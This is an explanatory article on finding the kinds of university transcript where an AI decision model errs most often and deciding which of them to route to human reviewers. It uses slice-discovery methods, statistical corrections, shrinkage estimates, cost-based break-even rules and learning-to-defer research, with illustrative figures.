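Chung, Kraska and colleagues point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) that the people who test a model often lack the expertise to name every group on which it does badly. Some groups are error-prone only because two features occur together. Their program, SliceFinder, searches a table of scored cases for groups defined by one or more features, such as scanned transcripts that use the quarter system. Machine-learning papers call these groups slices.

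The table below splits the example university's illustrative figures by file type. To keep the example simple, we assume the university has reference answers for all 12,000 transcripts.

| Segment | Electronic files | Error rate | Scans | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic, semester | 7,600 | 1.7% | 800 | 5% |
| Domestic, quarter | 1,500 | 2% | 300 | 20% |
| Trimester | 200 | 16% | 100 | 22% |
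| International | 400 | 11% | 800 | 27.5% |
| Illegible or unidentified | 0 | – | 300 | 14% |
| All transcripts | 9,700 | 2.4% | 2,300 | 16.7% |

The simplest way to search such data is to fit a shallow decision tree to the errors. At each step, the tree asks the yes-or-no question that best separates wrong decisions from right ones. On these figures, a tree using a standard measure of separation (Gini impurity) would first ask whether the transcript is a scan. It would then ask whether a scan comes from a domestic semester college, and whether an electronic file comes from a trimester college. This gives four groups:

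- 1,500 scans from anywhere except domestic semester colleges, with an error rate of 23%
- 200 electronic trimester transcripts, at 16%
- 800 domestic semester scans, at 5%
- 9,500 other electronic transcripts, at 2.1%

Staff can read these rules and apply them at intake. But a tree puts each transcript in only one group, which can hide a pattern. The 400 electronic international transcripts have an error rate of 11%, but the tree includes them in a group with an overall rate of 2.1%. Asking first whether the transcript is international would separate the errors almost as well as the tree's current first question, so a slightly different sample could produce a different tree. A deeper tree would find more groups, but they soon become tiny. When Chung and colleagues tried this on census data for about 30,000 people, two of the tree's top five groups contained only 7 and 5 people.

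SliceFinder can also search exhaustively, trying every single feature, then pairs, then larger combinations. A group qualifies if its errors are significantly more common than those in all other cases and the difference is also large. For the size of the difference, the program uses:

effect size = √2 × (average error inside − average error outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

Chung and colleagues use a threshold of 0.4 in some experiments. At that threshold, three groups in the example would qualify: international transcripts (0.59), scans (0.50) and trimester transcripts (0.42). SliceFinder does not subdivide a group that already qualifies, because a simple rule is easier to understand. It would never report quarter-system scans, since they fall within "scans". The university might then send all scans to staff, including the 800 domestic semester scans, which have an error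 rate of only 5%.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the groups with the largest errors. Their method gives every group a score and reports the highest:

score = a × (segment error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − a) × (all cases ÷ cases in segment − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small size, with the weight *a* setting the balance. The default weight in the paper's algorithm is 0.5, but at that value no group can score above zero, because the score reduces to half of (the group's share of all errors − 1) ÷ its share of all cases, and a share cannot exceed 1. The example below uses 0.95.

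The search begins with single features. International transcripts make up a tenth of all transcripts and have an error rate of 22%, compared with 5.15% overall. Their score is 0.95 × (22 ÷ 5.15 − 1) − 0.05 × (10 − 1), or 2.66. Quarter-system transcripts score −0.31 because their error rate is slightly below average.

Before checking pairs, the search works out which ones it can skip. A subset of the quarter-system transcripts can contain at most their 90 errors, and the method ignores groups smaller than 1% of the data, here 120 transcripts. The best possible subset would therefore have 90 errors in 120 transcripts and score about 7.9. This is higher than any score so far, so the search must check combinations within the quarter-system group even though the group itself scored badly. If the best possible score had been below zero, the search could have skipped them all. With these shortcuts,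 SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring groups without checking every combination.

The search then scores the pairs. It drops trimester scans because there are only 100 of them. The main results are:

| Group | Transcripts | Error rate | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| International scans | 800 | 27.5% | 3.42 |
| International | 1,200 | 22% | 2.66 |
| All scans | 2,300 | 16.7% | 1.92 |
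| Domestic quarter scans | 300 | 20% | 0.79 |
| Trimester | 300 | 18% | 0.42 |
| Domestic quarter | 1,800 | 5% | −0.31 |
| International electronic files | 400 | 11% | −0.37 |

Scanned transcripts account for 60 of the 90 quarter-system errors, so the university could treat them separately without changing how it handles the other 1,500 quarter-system transcripts. The errors may occur because some colleges print the key on the back of the transcript and the scan shows only the front. The score is a guide to where to look, but its cut-off at zero has no special meaning for routing. For example, electronic international transcripts score below zero but have twice the average error rate.

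A university can run this search with existing software. The *Sliceline* package on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, implements it and requires only a table of features and a list of errors.

Getting enough labelled cases is harder. A proportional sample of 1,000 transcripts would include only about 25 quarter-system scans, fewer than the 32 cases SliceLine requires by default for a group in a sample of that size. Large groups are easier to find. Chung and colleagues found most of the groups from their full census data in a sample of about 230 people, 1/128 of the data, but the largest of those groups covered nearly half the population. To find small groups, a college has to label more transcripts or lower the minimum, and lowering it produces more false alarms.

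### Finding groups without ready-made features

Some errors depend on things that no column in the table records, such as an unusual page layout or a stamp across the grades. Other methods look for such patterns in embeddings, which are vectors like those in the SUNY study but can also represent images. *Domino* (2022) describes a method that groups cases by their similarity and the kind of error the model made, then picks a phrase from a collection to describe each group. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a college could use it on a system bought from a vendor. According to *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, Domino handles natural images, medical images and time series.

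Researchers test these methods on data in which they already know where a model fails. In one well-known collection of bird photographs, for example, models tend to misclassify land birds shown against water. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four such image collections. It matched each known group to the discovered group that fitted it best, then measured the share of the discovered group that belonged to the known group, both among its ten most typical cases and across the whole discovered group. The table averages the results over the four collections, for one way of training the image model.

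| Method | Ten most typical cases | Whole group |
|---|---:|---:|
| CB-SLICE | 87% | 76% |
| Domino | 62% | 33% |
| HiBug2 | 46% | 45% |
| GEORGE | 43% | 27% |
| k-means (ordinary clustering) | 14% | 10% |
| Spotlight | 8% | 6% |

Ordinary clustering did badly, probably because it groups cases by similarity and ignores errors. CB-SLICE did best, but it works only with a model that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then uses them to reach its answer. Training such a model requires concept labels, which a college is unlikely to have for transcripts. Domino is more practical, but on average, only a third of the cases in a Domino group belonged to the known segment. A college that routed the whole group would send many unrelated cases to staff.

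These figures also understate the difficulty, because the researchers used the known answers to pick the best match, whereas a college would have to examine every discovered group. Nor do the figures measure how much of each known group a method found. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that this is hard to score because a method may split one known group into several or merge several into one. None of the four collections contains transcripts, so the results are better evidence about which methods to try first than about how well those methods would work in a registry.

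People also have to turn a discovered group into a rule. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested how people interpret these groups and found that different users explained the same group differently. It also found that a description could fit most of a group even though the model did not do badly on all the images that matched it. Suppose a method groups 30 misread transcripts and most come from Brazil. An evaluator might conclude that Brazilian transcripts are error-prone, even though the model reads hundreds of others correctly. The college should therefore write down the proposed rule, draw a new random sample from all transcripts that match it, and measure the error rate in that sample.

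Some groups are easy for a person to recognise but hard to define in a rule. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied a way to find more members of such a group with less labelling. A person labels a few examples as in or out of the group, and a simple classifier learns from them. The person then labels the cases where the classifier's prediction is least certain, and the process repeats. Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments, using a language model's internal representation of each one.

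For a group of comments defined by readers' disagreement, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, while a simpler classifier needed 3,500 to reach 81.0%. Finding groups defined by an identity, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels, probably because those comments share words. For some groups defined by readers' reactions, results barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. By analogy, transcripts with narrative assessments instead of grades should be easier to find than those with ambiguous course descriptions.

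Accuracy can be misleading when the group is small. If 20% of comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. Someone also has to suspect the group before the method can be used, so it is more useful for marking out a suspected segment than for discovering an unknown one.

### Groups that look bad by chance

If a college tests 200 segments at the usual 5% significance level, about 10 will appear to have a higher error rate than the rest even if none does. With only 8 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is already 34% (1 − 0.95^8).

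Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with their method, because it reports only a few large groups and people inspect the results. This is reasonable for the big datasets they had in mind, but less so for a college with 1,000 labelled transcripts and a minimum group size of 32. If the true error rate were 5.15% everywhere, a group of 32 would still have a 2.3% chance of containing at least 5 errors, three times the average rate. Among 200 such groups, four or five would have that many errors by chance.

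The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 candidate segments, each needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 200, or 0.00025. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one.) The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many segments where the difference is real.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false segments among those reported. The college sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00025, the second with 0.0005, the third with 0.00075 and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that segment and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.004, and all later ones exceed their limits. Bonferroni would report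 two segments and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

Both procedures require the total number of tests, but an analyst exploring data often keeps thinking of new ones, so Chung and colleagues use a method called alpha-investing. The analyst starts with an allowance of error, uses some on each test, and regains some with each discovery. SliceFinder uses much of its allowance on early tests because it starts with large groups that have large differences, which are the most likely to be real. In the census experiment, this approach identified problem groups slightly more accurately than the other two corrections.

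Even after a correction, the estimated error rates of the segments that pass will tend to be too high, because the search selects segments partly because they happened to have unusually many errors in the sample. The best remedy is to confirm each candidate on data not used in the search. The college can set aside half of its labelled transcripts at the start or label new ones later.

Confirmation needs far fewer tests than the search. If the example university carries five candidate segments forward, it can test each at the 1% level. With 100 fresh transcripts per candidate, a segment would pass if at least 12 of them were wrong. A segment with a true error rate of 18% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with the average rate of 5.15% only about 0.5% of the time. The fresh transcripts also give an unbiased estimate of each segment's error rate, if the university reports the estimates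 for every candidate it tested, not only those that passed.

### Estimating error rates for small groups

Many groups are too small to confirm in this way, and every extra feature makes them smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows this with hospital records. In one sample of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. A university that divides its international transcripts by country will face the same problem.

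Suppose the model is wrong on 3 of 8 transcripts from one country. The observed error rate is 37.5%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 14% to 69%. The university also knows that the average for international transcripts is 22%. *Shrinkage* combines the two figures by moving the country's rate towards the average:

estimate = w × country's observed rate + (1 − w) × international average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

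Here τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates between countries, and σ² is the variance of this country's observed rate due to chance. The formula for w minimises the expected squared error, which is w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ² if the chance error and the real differences between countries are independent. The first term comes from relying on the observed rate, which includes chance error, and the second comes from relying on the average, which ignores real differences.

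If true rates vary between countries with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, τ² is 0.08², or 0.0064. The chance variance for 8 transcripts is 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 8, or about 0.0215. The weight w is therefore about 0.23, and the estimate is 0.23 × 37.5% + 0.77 × 22%, or about 26%. With 30 errors in 80 transcripts, the observed rate would still be 37.5%, but w would rise to 0.75 and the estimate to about 34%.

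The calculation bases the chance variance on the international average of 22%, because a country with no errors would otherwise have a variance of zero. The textbook interval has the same flaw. For a country with no errors in 8 transcripts, the estimated error rate is about 17%.

The university can estimate τ from its own data by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the observed rates, which leaves an estimate of τ². If it had 8 transcripts from each of many countries, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 17 points even though the true rates varied by only 8, so skipping the subtraction would roughly double its estimate of how much countries differ.

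Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this kind of shrinkage on language models' answers to questions on many topics. They moved each topic's score towards a regression's prediction rather than towards a single average. Compared with using each topic's own score, this lowered the mean squared error by 30% on average and made the confidence intervals about 20% narrower. The gain was largest for topics with few questions. On one collection where most topics had plenty of questions, shrinkage made the estimates slightly worse.

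The results of shrinkage depend heavily on the value the estimates move towards. Kawano and colleagues found that shrinking towards one common average barely helped in their test with 34 types of task. Most of the improvement came from adding information about each type, such as how often earlier models had answered its questions correctly. But Herlihy and colleagues gained substantially from shrinking towards a common average, probably because many of their groups were very small and did not differ much. A university should at least move a country's rate towards the international average of 22% rather than the overall average of 5.15%. It could do better by predicting each country's rate from features such as its grading scale and its share of scans.

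Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, models each group's error rate as the sum of an effect for each feature and a further effect for the particular combination of features. A penalty keeps these effects small unless the data support larger ones. The estimate for scanned transcripts from a country with only a few of them can then draw on data from other scans and from the country's electronic files. The method's estimates for small groups were much more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while remaining reliable.

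In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to several organisations that use the same model and share only summary figures for their groups. In one test, they treated 50 US states and territories as separate organisations using a model that predicted people's incomes. Combining the summaries typically halved the error in the estimates compared with using each organisation's own group rates, and it improved the estimates for all but two organisations. In their tests, adding even one other organisation helped. Colleges that buy the same transcript system could share error counts by country in this way without exchanging student records, as long as they defined errors the same way.

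Shrinkage also makes groups look more similar than they are, and Khodak and colleagues warn that this can make a model seem fairer than it is. If the true error rate for the country with 3 errors in 8 transcripts were 40%, an estimate of 26% would hide much of the problem. Under the assumptions above, the interval around that estimate runs from about 12% to 39%, which is wide enough to justify labeling more transcripts from the country before drawing any conclusion about it.

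### Separating overlapping causes

A segment can have a high error rate because of another feature its cases share. International transcripts often use unfamiliar grading scales, and many also arrive as scans. A *cross-table*, which shows the error rate for every combination of the two features, can help separate these explanations. The table below divides the example university's 1,200 international transcripts, again with illustrative figures.

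| Grading scale | Electronic files | Scans | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 24 of 240 wrong (10%) | 40 of 160 wrong (25%) | 64 of 400 wrong (16%) |
| Unfamiliar | 20 of 160 wrong (12.5%) | 180 of 640 wrong (28%) | 200 of 800 wrong (25%) |
| Both | 44 of 400 wrong (11%) | 220 of 800 wrong (27.5%) | 264 of 1,200 wrong (22%) |

Scans are the main problem. Scanning adds about 15 points to the error rate whichever grading scale the transcript uses, while an unfamiliar scale adds only about 3 points within each file type. The gap in the right-hand column is wider, at 25% for unfamiliar scales and 16% for the others, because four-fifths of the transcripts with unfamiliar scales are scans, compared with two-fifths of the others. A rule based on grading scale would send staff 160 electronic files with an error rate of 12.5% and miss 160 scans with a rate of 25%.

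The comparison is less certain if the university checks only a sample of transcripts. If it checked 100 in each cell and found 25 errors in one cell, the 95% confidence interval for that cell's error rate would run from 18% to 34%. The university could detect the effect of scanning but probably not that of the grading scale.

With more than two or three features, a cross-table has too many cells to read. Herlihy and colleagues compare regression models instead. One model might predict errors from file type alone and another from file type and grading scale. If the second fits significantly better, the grading scale matters even after allowing for file type. A third model can test whether combining an unfamiliar scale with a scan is worse than the sum of their separate effects. In the example it is barely worse, since the separate effects predict an error rate of 27.5% for that cell and the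 actual rate is 28%.

These comparisons can still mislead if a third factor affects both features. For instance, scans might come mostly from countries whose course titles are hard to match. To check this, the university could print and scan a random sample of electronic international transcripts, then compare the model's decisions on the two versions. The country, courses and grading scale would stay the same, so any consistent difference would come from the scanning. The test might understate the problem, because a new office scan is usually cleaner than a student's photograph of an old document.

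Another mistake is to count related cases as if they were independent. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a study of speech-recognition errors in 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, race and gender together seemed to have an effect beyond their separate ones (p < 0.001). The evidence for this extra effect disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings, although the separate effects remained.

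Transcripts from one institution are similarly related, because they share a layout, a key and a grading scale. If the model gets 40 transcripts from one country wrong and 38 come from the same university, the problem is probably with that university's transcripts, and the errors are little evidence about the rest of the country. A college should therefore count both the transcripts and the institutions that contribute to a segment's errors.

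## Deciding which segments go to people by default

Sending a segment to staff by default makes sense only if they prevent enough errors to justify the expense of their time and the student's longer wait. A high AI error rate is not enough on its own, because staff also make mistakes.

### The break-even error rate

If the model decides a transcript, the expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error. If a person decides it, the college pays for the review and the delay, and some errors remain. The share of cases still wrong after human review is the *residual human error*. A college should route a segment when:

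(m − h) × L > c + d

Here m is the segment error rate, h the residual human error, L the average cost of an error, c the cost of a review and d the cost of the delay. Solving for m gives the break-even error rate, above which routing pays:

break-even rate = h + (c + d) ÷ L

Suppose that at the example university the residual human error rate is 4%, an error costs $300, a review costs $18 and the delay costs $6. These figures are illustrative, like the error rates. The $300 covers the staff time needed to correct a record and the average loss to the student. The break-even rate is then 4% + ($18 + $6) ÷ $300, or 12%.

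| Segment | Model error rate | Error cost avoided per transcript | Gain after $24 for review and delay | Gain per year if routed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic, semester | 2% | −$6 | −$30 | −$252,000 |
| Domestic, quarter | 5% | $3 | −$21 | −$37,800 |
| Trimester | 18% | $42 | $18 | $5,400 |
| International | 22% | $54 | $30 | $36,000 |
| Illegible or unidentified | 14% | $30 | $6 | $1,800 |

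The university should therefore route its trimester, international and illegible or unidentified transcripts to staff, and leave both kinds of domestic transcript on the automated path. Staff would decide 1,800 transcripts, or 15% of the total. The other 85% is the *coverage*, the share of cases decided on the automated path. The next table compares this choice with three alternatives.

| Transcripts sent to staff | Number | Total errors | Cost of errors | Cost of review and delay | Total cost |
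|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 618 | $185,400 | $0 | $185,400 |
| Three segments | 1,800 | 330 | $99,000 | $43,200 | $142,200 |
| Three segments plus quarter | 3,600 | 312 | $93,600 | $86,400 | $180,000 |
| All | 12,000 | 480 | $144,000 | $288,000 | $432,000 |

Sending everything to staff would produce more errors than sending 15%, because staff would get 336 domestic semester transcripts wrong, compared with 168 for the model. Adding the quarter-system transcripts to the queue would prevent 18 more errors, but each would cost $2,400 to prevent.

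The rule works better on narrower segments. In the illustrative breakdown by file type, the error rate was 20% for quarter-system scans and 11% for electronic international files. Applying the 12% threshold to these groups would add 300 quarter-system scans to the queue and remove 400 electronic international files. Staff would review 1,700 transcripts instead of 1,800, total errors would fall from 330 to 310, and the university would save another $8,400 a year. For simplicity, most of the calculations below use the five original segments.

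### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The cost of an error and the residual human error are both hard to estimate. The table below shows how much each could vary before the decision about a segment changed, with the other figures held constant.

| Segment | Route if an error costs more than | Route if residual human error is below |
|---|---:|---:|
| International | $133 | 14% |
| Trimester | $171 | 10% |
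| Illegible or unidentified | $240 | 6% |
| Domestic, quarter | $2,400 | Never, at $300 per error |
| Domestic, semester | Never | Never, at $300 per error |

The university would send the same three segments to human review at any error cost between $240 and $2,400, so it can use a rough figure, but it has to decide whose costs to count. If correcting a record costs the registry $50 and the university ignores the student's loss, the break-even rate rises to 52% and no segment qualifies for review by default. For a student who has to repeat a course, the loss could be far more than $300.

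The average cost should reflect the errors the model actually makes, because a count of errors can be misleading. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) put a price on language models' mistakes in 100 invented tax cases. An overstated tax bill cost the full amount of the overstatement, and a large understatement cost a 20% penalty. OpenAI's o3 got fewer cases wrong than GPT-4.1 (44 compared with 52), but its mistakes cost about $6,400 per case on average, compared with about $530 for GPT-4.1. A college could face the same problem if the model's errors on international transcripts tended to delay graduation and its errors on domestic ones did not.

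The calculation also assumes that staff are wrong on 4% of transcripts in every segment. They probably make more mistakes where the model does, since a faded scan is hard for anyone to read. If staff got 10% of the illegible transcripts wrong, a $24 review would avoid only $12 of error costs, and the university would do better to ask the student for a clearer copy. If the staff error rate in every segment were 9.4%, the loss rate in the Minnesota audit, the break-even rate would rise to 17.4%, which the trimester segment would barely exceed. A college should therefore measure its own staff's accuracy, by segment if it can.

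Reviewers may also become less accurate as their workload grows. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire with each further case. One simulated reviewer peaks at 95% accuracy and declines towards 50%. The curves are based on psychological research, not measurements of real reviewers, but even a small effect would matter here. If adding the quarter-system transcripts to the queue raised reviewers' residual error rate from 4% to 4.5%, the extra mistakes would cancel out all 18 errors prevented. If the rate rose to 6%, total errors would be 384 instead of 330.

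The segment error rate is an estimate too. If evaluators found 21 errors in a sample of 150 illegible transcripts, the estimate would be 14%, but the 95% interval would run from 9% to 20% and include the threshold. The university can still act on its best estimate, because a wrong decision this close to the threshold costs little. If the true rate were 9%, sending the segment to people would waste about $2,700 a year, while having two evaluators check another 150 transcripts would cost $5,400.

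### Repair or review

Fixing the cause of a segment's errors can be cheaper than reviewing each transcript. Suppose that 40 of the 54 illustrative trimester errors come from the wrong multiplier. Staff could compile a table of the credit unit each trimester college uses, and ordinary software could look up the multiplier there. The 14 remaining errors would cost $4,200 a year and give the segment an error rate of 4.7%, well below the break-even rate. Reviewing the segment costs $10,800 a year, including the errors reviewers make, so fixing the cause is cheaper if the table costs less than $6,600 a year to build and maintain.

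A repair can be worth its cost even where human review is not. Sending all the quarter-system transcripts to reviewers would cost $43,200 a year and prevent 18 errors. If a similar table prevented 60 of that segment's 90 errors, it would save $18,000 in error costs, and the table would probably cost much less than that.

Jurayj and colleagues found that written rules made a large difference to results on their tax cases. They counted each case referred to a person as costing $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes. When GPT-5, a 2025 model, worked directly from the text of the law, it got 24 of the 100 cases wrong. The average cost was $299 a case, slightly more than referring every case, although this estimate was very uncertain. The researchers then supplied the tax rules as a hand-written logic program, along with five similar worked cases, so the model only had to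 translate the facts of each case and the program did the calculation. This version got 9 cases wrong, gave no answer in 5 and cost about $16 a case.

They also tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed. Errors fell from 9 to 6, but referrals rose from 5 to 10 and the average cost rose to $29. The extra referrals cost more than the errors they prevented, just as they would for the quarter-system transcripts. None of these figures includes the work of writing the rules by hand, which should be less for a college because its credit conversion rules are much simpler than tax law.

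Repair works best when many errors share a cause and a clear rule gives the right answer, as with credit conversion. Errors on international transcripts are likely to have many causes, so a college might send that segment to human review while it fixes the most common causes. Repairs can also introduce new errors. For example, a table with one entry per college would fail for colleges that have changed their academic calendar, such as the University of Cincinnati. The college should test the repaired system on a fresh random sample before it stops sending a segment to human review.

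### Evidence for splitting cases

The best evidence on dividing cases between people and models comes from medicine. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied retinal photographs, which doctors use to decide whether a patient with diabetes needs to see a specialist. Several doctors discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade, which served as the reference answer. Doctors working alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model about 4%. With the best division of the photographs between them, the error rate was about 3.5%.

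To divide the photographs, the researchers trained one model to predict the chance that a doctor would be wrong and another to predict the chance that the diagnostic model would be. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, gave the diagnostic model those where its advantage was largest, and tried different cut-off points. A split helped partly because doctors were more accurate than the model on about 5% of the photographs, even though the model was better overall. It also freed doctors' time. If the model takes half the photographs, two doctors can grade each of the others instead of one, without increasing the total number of gradings by doctors.

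A second review would be harder to justify at the example university. At $18 a review and $300 an error, it would have to lower the error rate by more than 6 percentage points to save money, but only 4% of transcripts are still wrong after the first review.

Raghu and colleagues also considered people who regard a machine's error as worse than a doctor's. The model made no errors on the 44% of photographs ranked most suitable for automation, so even these people could accept automating those cases. A college with the same preference would use a lower break-even rate. If the example university considered each model error as bad as two human errors, its break-even rate would fall from 12% to 6%.

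That study used gradings that doctors had already made, but a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested a split on women attending breast screening. Radiologists read about a third of the mammograms, and the AI system cleared the rest as low risk. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the share of women recalled for further tests rose by almost as much. The trial included 31,301 women and reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The AI system also gave the radiologists decision support, so the split alone may not explain the extra cancers found.

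Economic models disagree about how much to automate. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (2025) used data from an AI contest and estimated that delegating some mammograms to AI could cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than relying on radiologists alone. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the UK programme and found that replacing both human readers with AI was the best value, saving £160 per woman. Keeping both readers and adding AI produced the largest health gain but cost £317,423 per extra year of healthy life, far above the analysis's £20,000 threshold.

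Where the dividing line falls also matters. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compared several arrangements based on a risk score from 0 to 10. The cheapest used AI alone for scores up to 7 and one radiologist for the rest, but its health gain was less than half that of the main arrangement, which used two radiologists for the higher scores. A college that looked only at its registry's budget could likewise choose a cheaper arrangement without noticing that its results were worse.

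### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* replaces the list of segments with a trained model that assigns each case to the person or the AI system. Older methods, which date to 1970, passed a case to a person whenever the AI system's prediction was uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the newer approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who objected that the older methods ignored how well the person would do.

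*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule when all errors cost the same and review is free: the system should defer to a person if, given everything it can observe about the case, the person is more likely to be right than the model. The cost rule for segments makes the same comparison but adds the costs of review and delay. It also uses only the segment, so it treats all 1,200 of the example university's international transcripts alike, whereas a learned rule could separate them by country, layout and subject.

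A learned rule is more detailed than a segment rule, but it needs much more data on human errors. It needs many individual cases with both a reference answer and a person's decision, rather than one human error rate per segment. If staff are wrong on 4% of transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 40 human errors, or about eight per evaluator if there are five.

Standard methods for teams require even more reviews, because every expert must answer every training case. Five evaluators and 1,000 transcripts would mean 5,000 reviews, or $90,000 at $18 each. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) chooses which expert to ask about each case. It matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries.

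Alves and colleagues need only one expert's answer per case. Their method also keeps each person's workload within a limit, which a manager can change from day to day without retraining the system. In tests on fraud alerts, it lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with other methods, although the nine fraud analysts were simulated. They advise against a common design that trains the main model only on the cases it will keep, because such a model would do badly on the other cases if staff were away and it had to decide them.

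Even with more data, a learned rule generally falls short of the ideal when people use information that the system cannot observe, as Nalisnick and colleagues show. Suppose the model is right on 90% of a group of foreign transcripts. An evaluator is right on 99% of those from colleges she has dealt with before and 70% of the others, and each kind makes up half the group. Her average is 84.5%, so a rule that cannot tell which colleges she knows will give the whole group to the model, even though she would do better on the half from colleges she knows. Recording which colleges each evaluator knows would fix this case, but evaluators' knowledge is often harder to record.

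### When reviewers are scarce

The break-even rule assumes that the college can review every transcript that qualifies. If it cannot, it should start with the cases where people have the largest advantage over the model and continue until it runs out of capacity. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that this maximises accuracy when one person and one model share the work. With more people or models, the best policy is to subtract a *shadow price* from each one's expected accuracy and assign the case to whichever scores highest. The shadow price is the value of a place in that person's or model's workload.

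If the example university could review only 1,000 transcripts, all of them should be international, and the model would decide the other 200 international ones. Capacity for one more review would then be worth $30, the net gain from routing an international transcript to staff. With capacity for 1,400, staff could review all 1,200 international transcripts and 200 trimester ones, and one more review would be worth $18. Beyond 1,800, extra capacity would be worth nothing. The university could use these values to decide whether to pay for overtime.

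This ranking assumes that every review takes equally long. If an international transcript takes 40 minutes to review and a trimester transcript takes 15, an hour of review avoids $81 of error costs on international transcripts and $168 on trimester ones. In that case, staff should review the trimester transcripts first.

Wu and colleagues also test a system that learns each participant's strengths as it assigns cases. A participant who has received more than their share of cases becomes less likely to get the next one. In one test, a human annotator and an image classifier shared a set of noisy photographs, and the learned assignment led to fewer errors than random assignment at every capacity tested. It did not always beat the better participant working alone, since a capacity limit can force some cases onto the weaker one. In a test on bank data with two models, assigning cases in batches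 of 100 was slightly more accurate than assigning them one at a time. Colleges that receive many transcripts at once could also assign them in batches.

A fixed charge for delay is another simplification, because each new case holds up the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect and shows that the system should defer less as the queue grows. If the cost of delay at the example university rose from $6 to $30 during the busiest weeks, the break-even rate would rise from 12% to 20%, and only international transcripts would go to people by default.

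Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, which makes deferral look better than it is. They also identify a danger for any system that learns from its own referrals. Such a system gets evidence of whether the model was right only when a person reviews the case. A few lucky results can make the model look reliable on one type of case, after which the system stops sending that type to people and the mistake goes undetected. Their method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. A college that uses default routing needs random audits of the automated path for the same reason.

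### Choosing a plain rule or a learned one

A plain segment rule is usually better when a college has few records of human errors or when its evaluators rely on information the system cannot observe. Staff can apply the rule at intake and explain it to a student in one sentence. They can also estimate how many transcripts will need human review, which helps with planning. The college can still use the model's confidence score to find doubtful cases in the segments that stay automated.

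A learned rule is more attractive when an organisation handles very many cases, already has human decisions and reference answers for many of them, and finds that error rates still vary widely within its segments. Raghu and colleagues had several doctors' grades for each photograph in their evaluation data. Few registries would have several people's decisions on each transcript.

Volume matters because a learned rule costs money to build and maintain. With the narrower segments, the example university's remaining errors cost $93,000 a year. If a learned rule reduced that by 8.4%, the average improvement in Alves and colleagues' simulations, it would save about $7,800 a year. Having a person review each of 1,000 training transcripts once would cost $18,000, which the savings would not cover until the third year, even if the software were free.

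## Using the model's confidence score alongside the segment

A segment rule that sends every foreign transcript to staff covers both a clean electronic transcript from a well-known university and a blurred photograph of one from a closed college. The confidence score can separate these cases if the model's wrong answers tend to get low scores.

### Thresholds and coverage

A *selective classifier* accepts the model's decision if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases accepted, and usually also lowers the error rate among those cases. The accuracy–coverage curve shows the accuracy of the accepted cases at every level of coverage. The table gives three points on an illustrative curve for the example university.

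| Threshold | Transcripts accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12,000 | 100% | 618 | 5.15% |
| 0.88 | 10,425 | 87% | 235 | 2.3% |
| 0.97 | 8,000 | 67% | 120 | 1.5% |

The university's break-even error rate was 12%, so it should accept a decision that has at least an 88% chance of being right. A confidence threshold of 0.88 applies this rule correctly only if decisions with a score of 0.88 are right 88% of the time.

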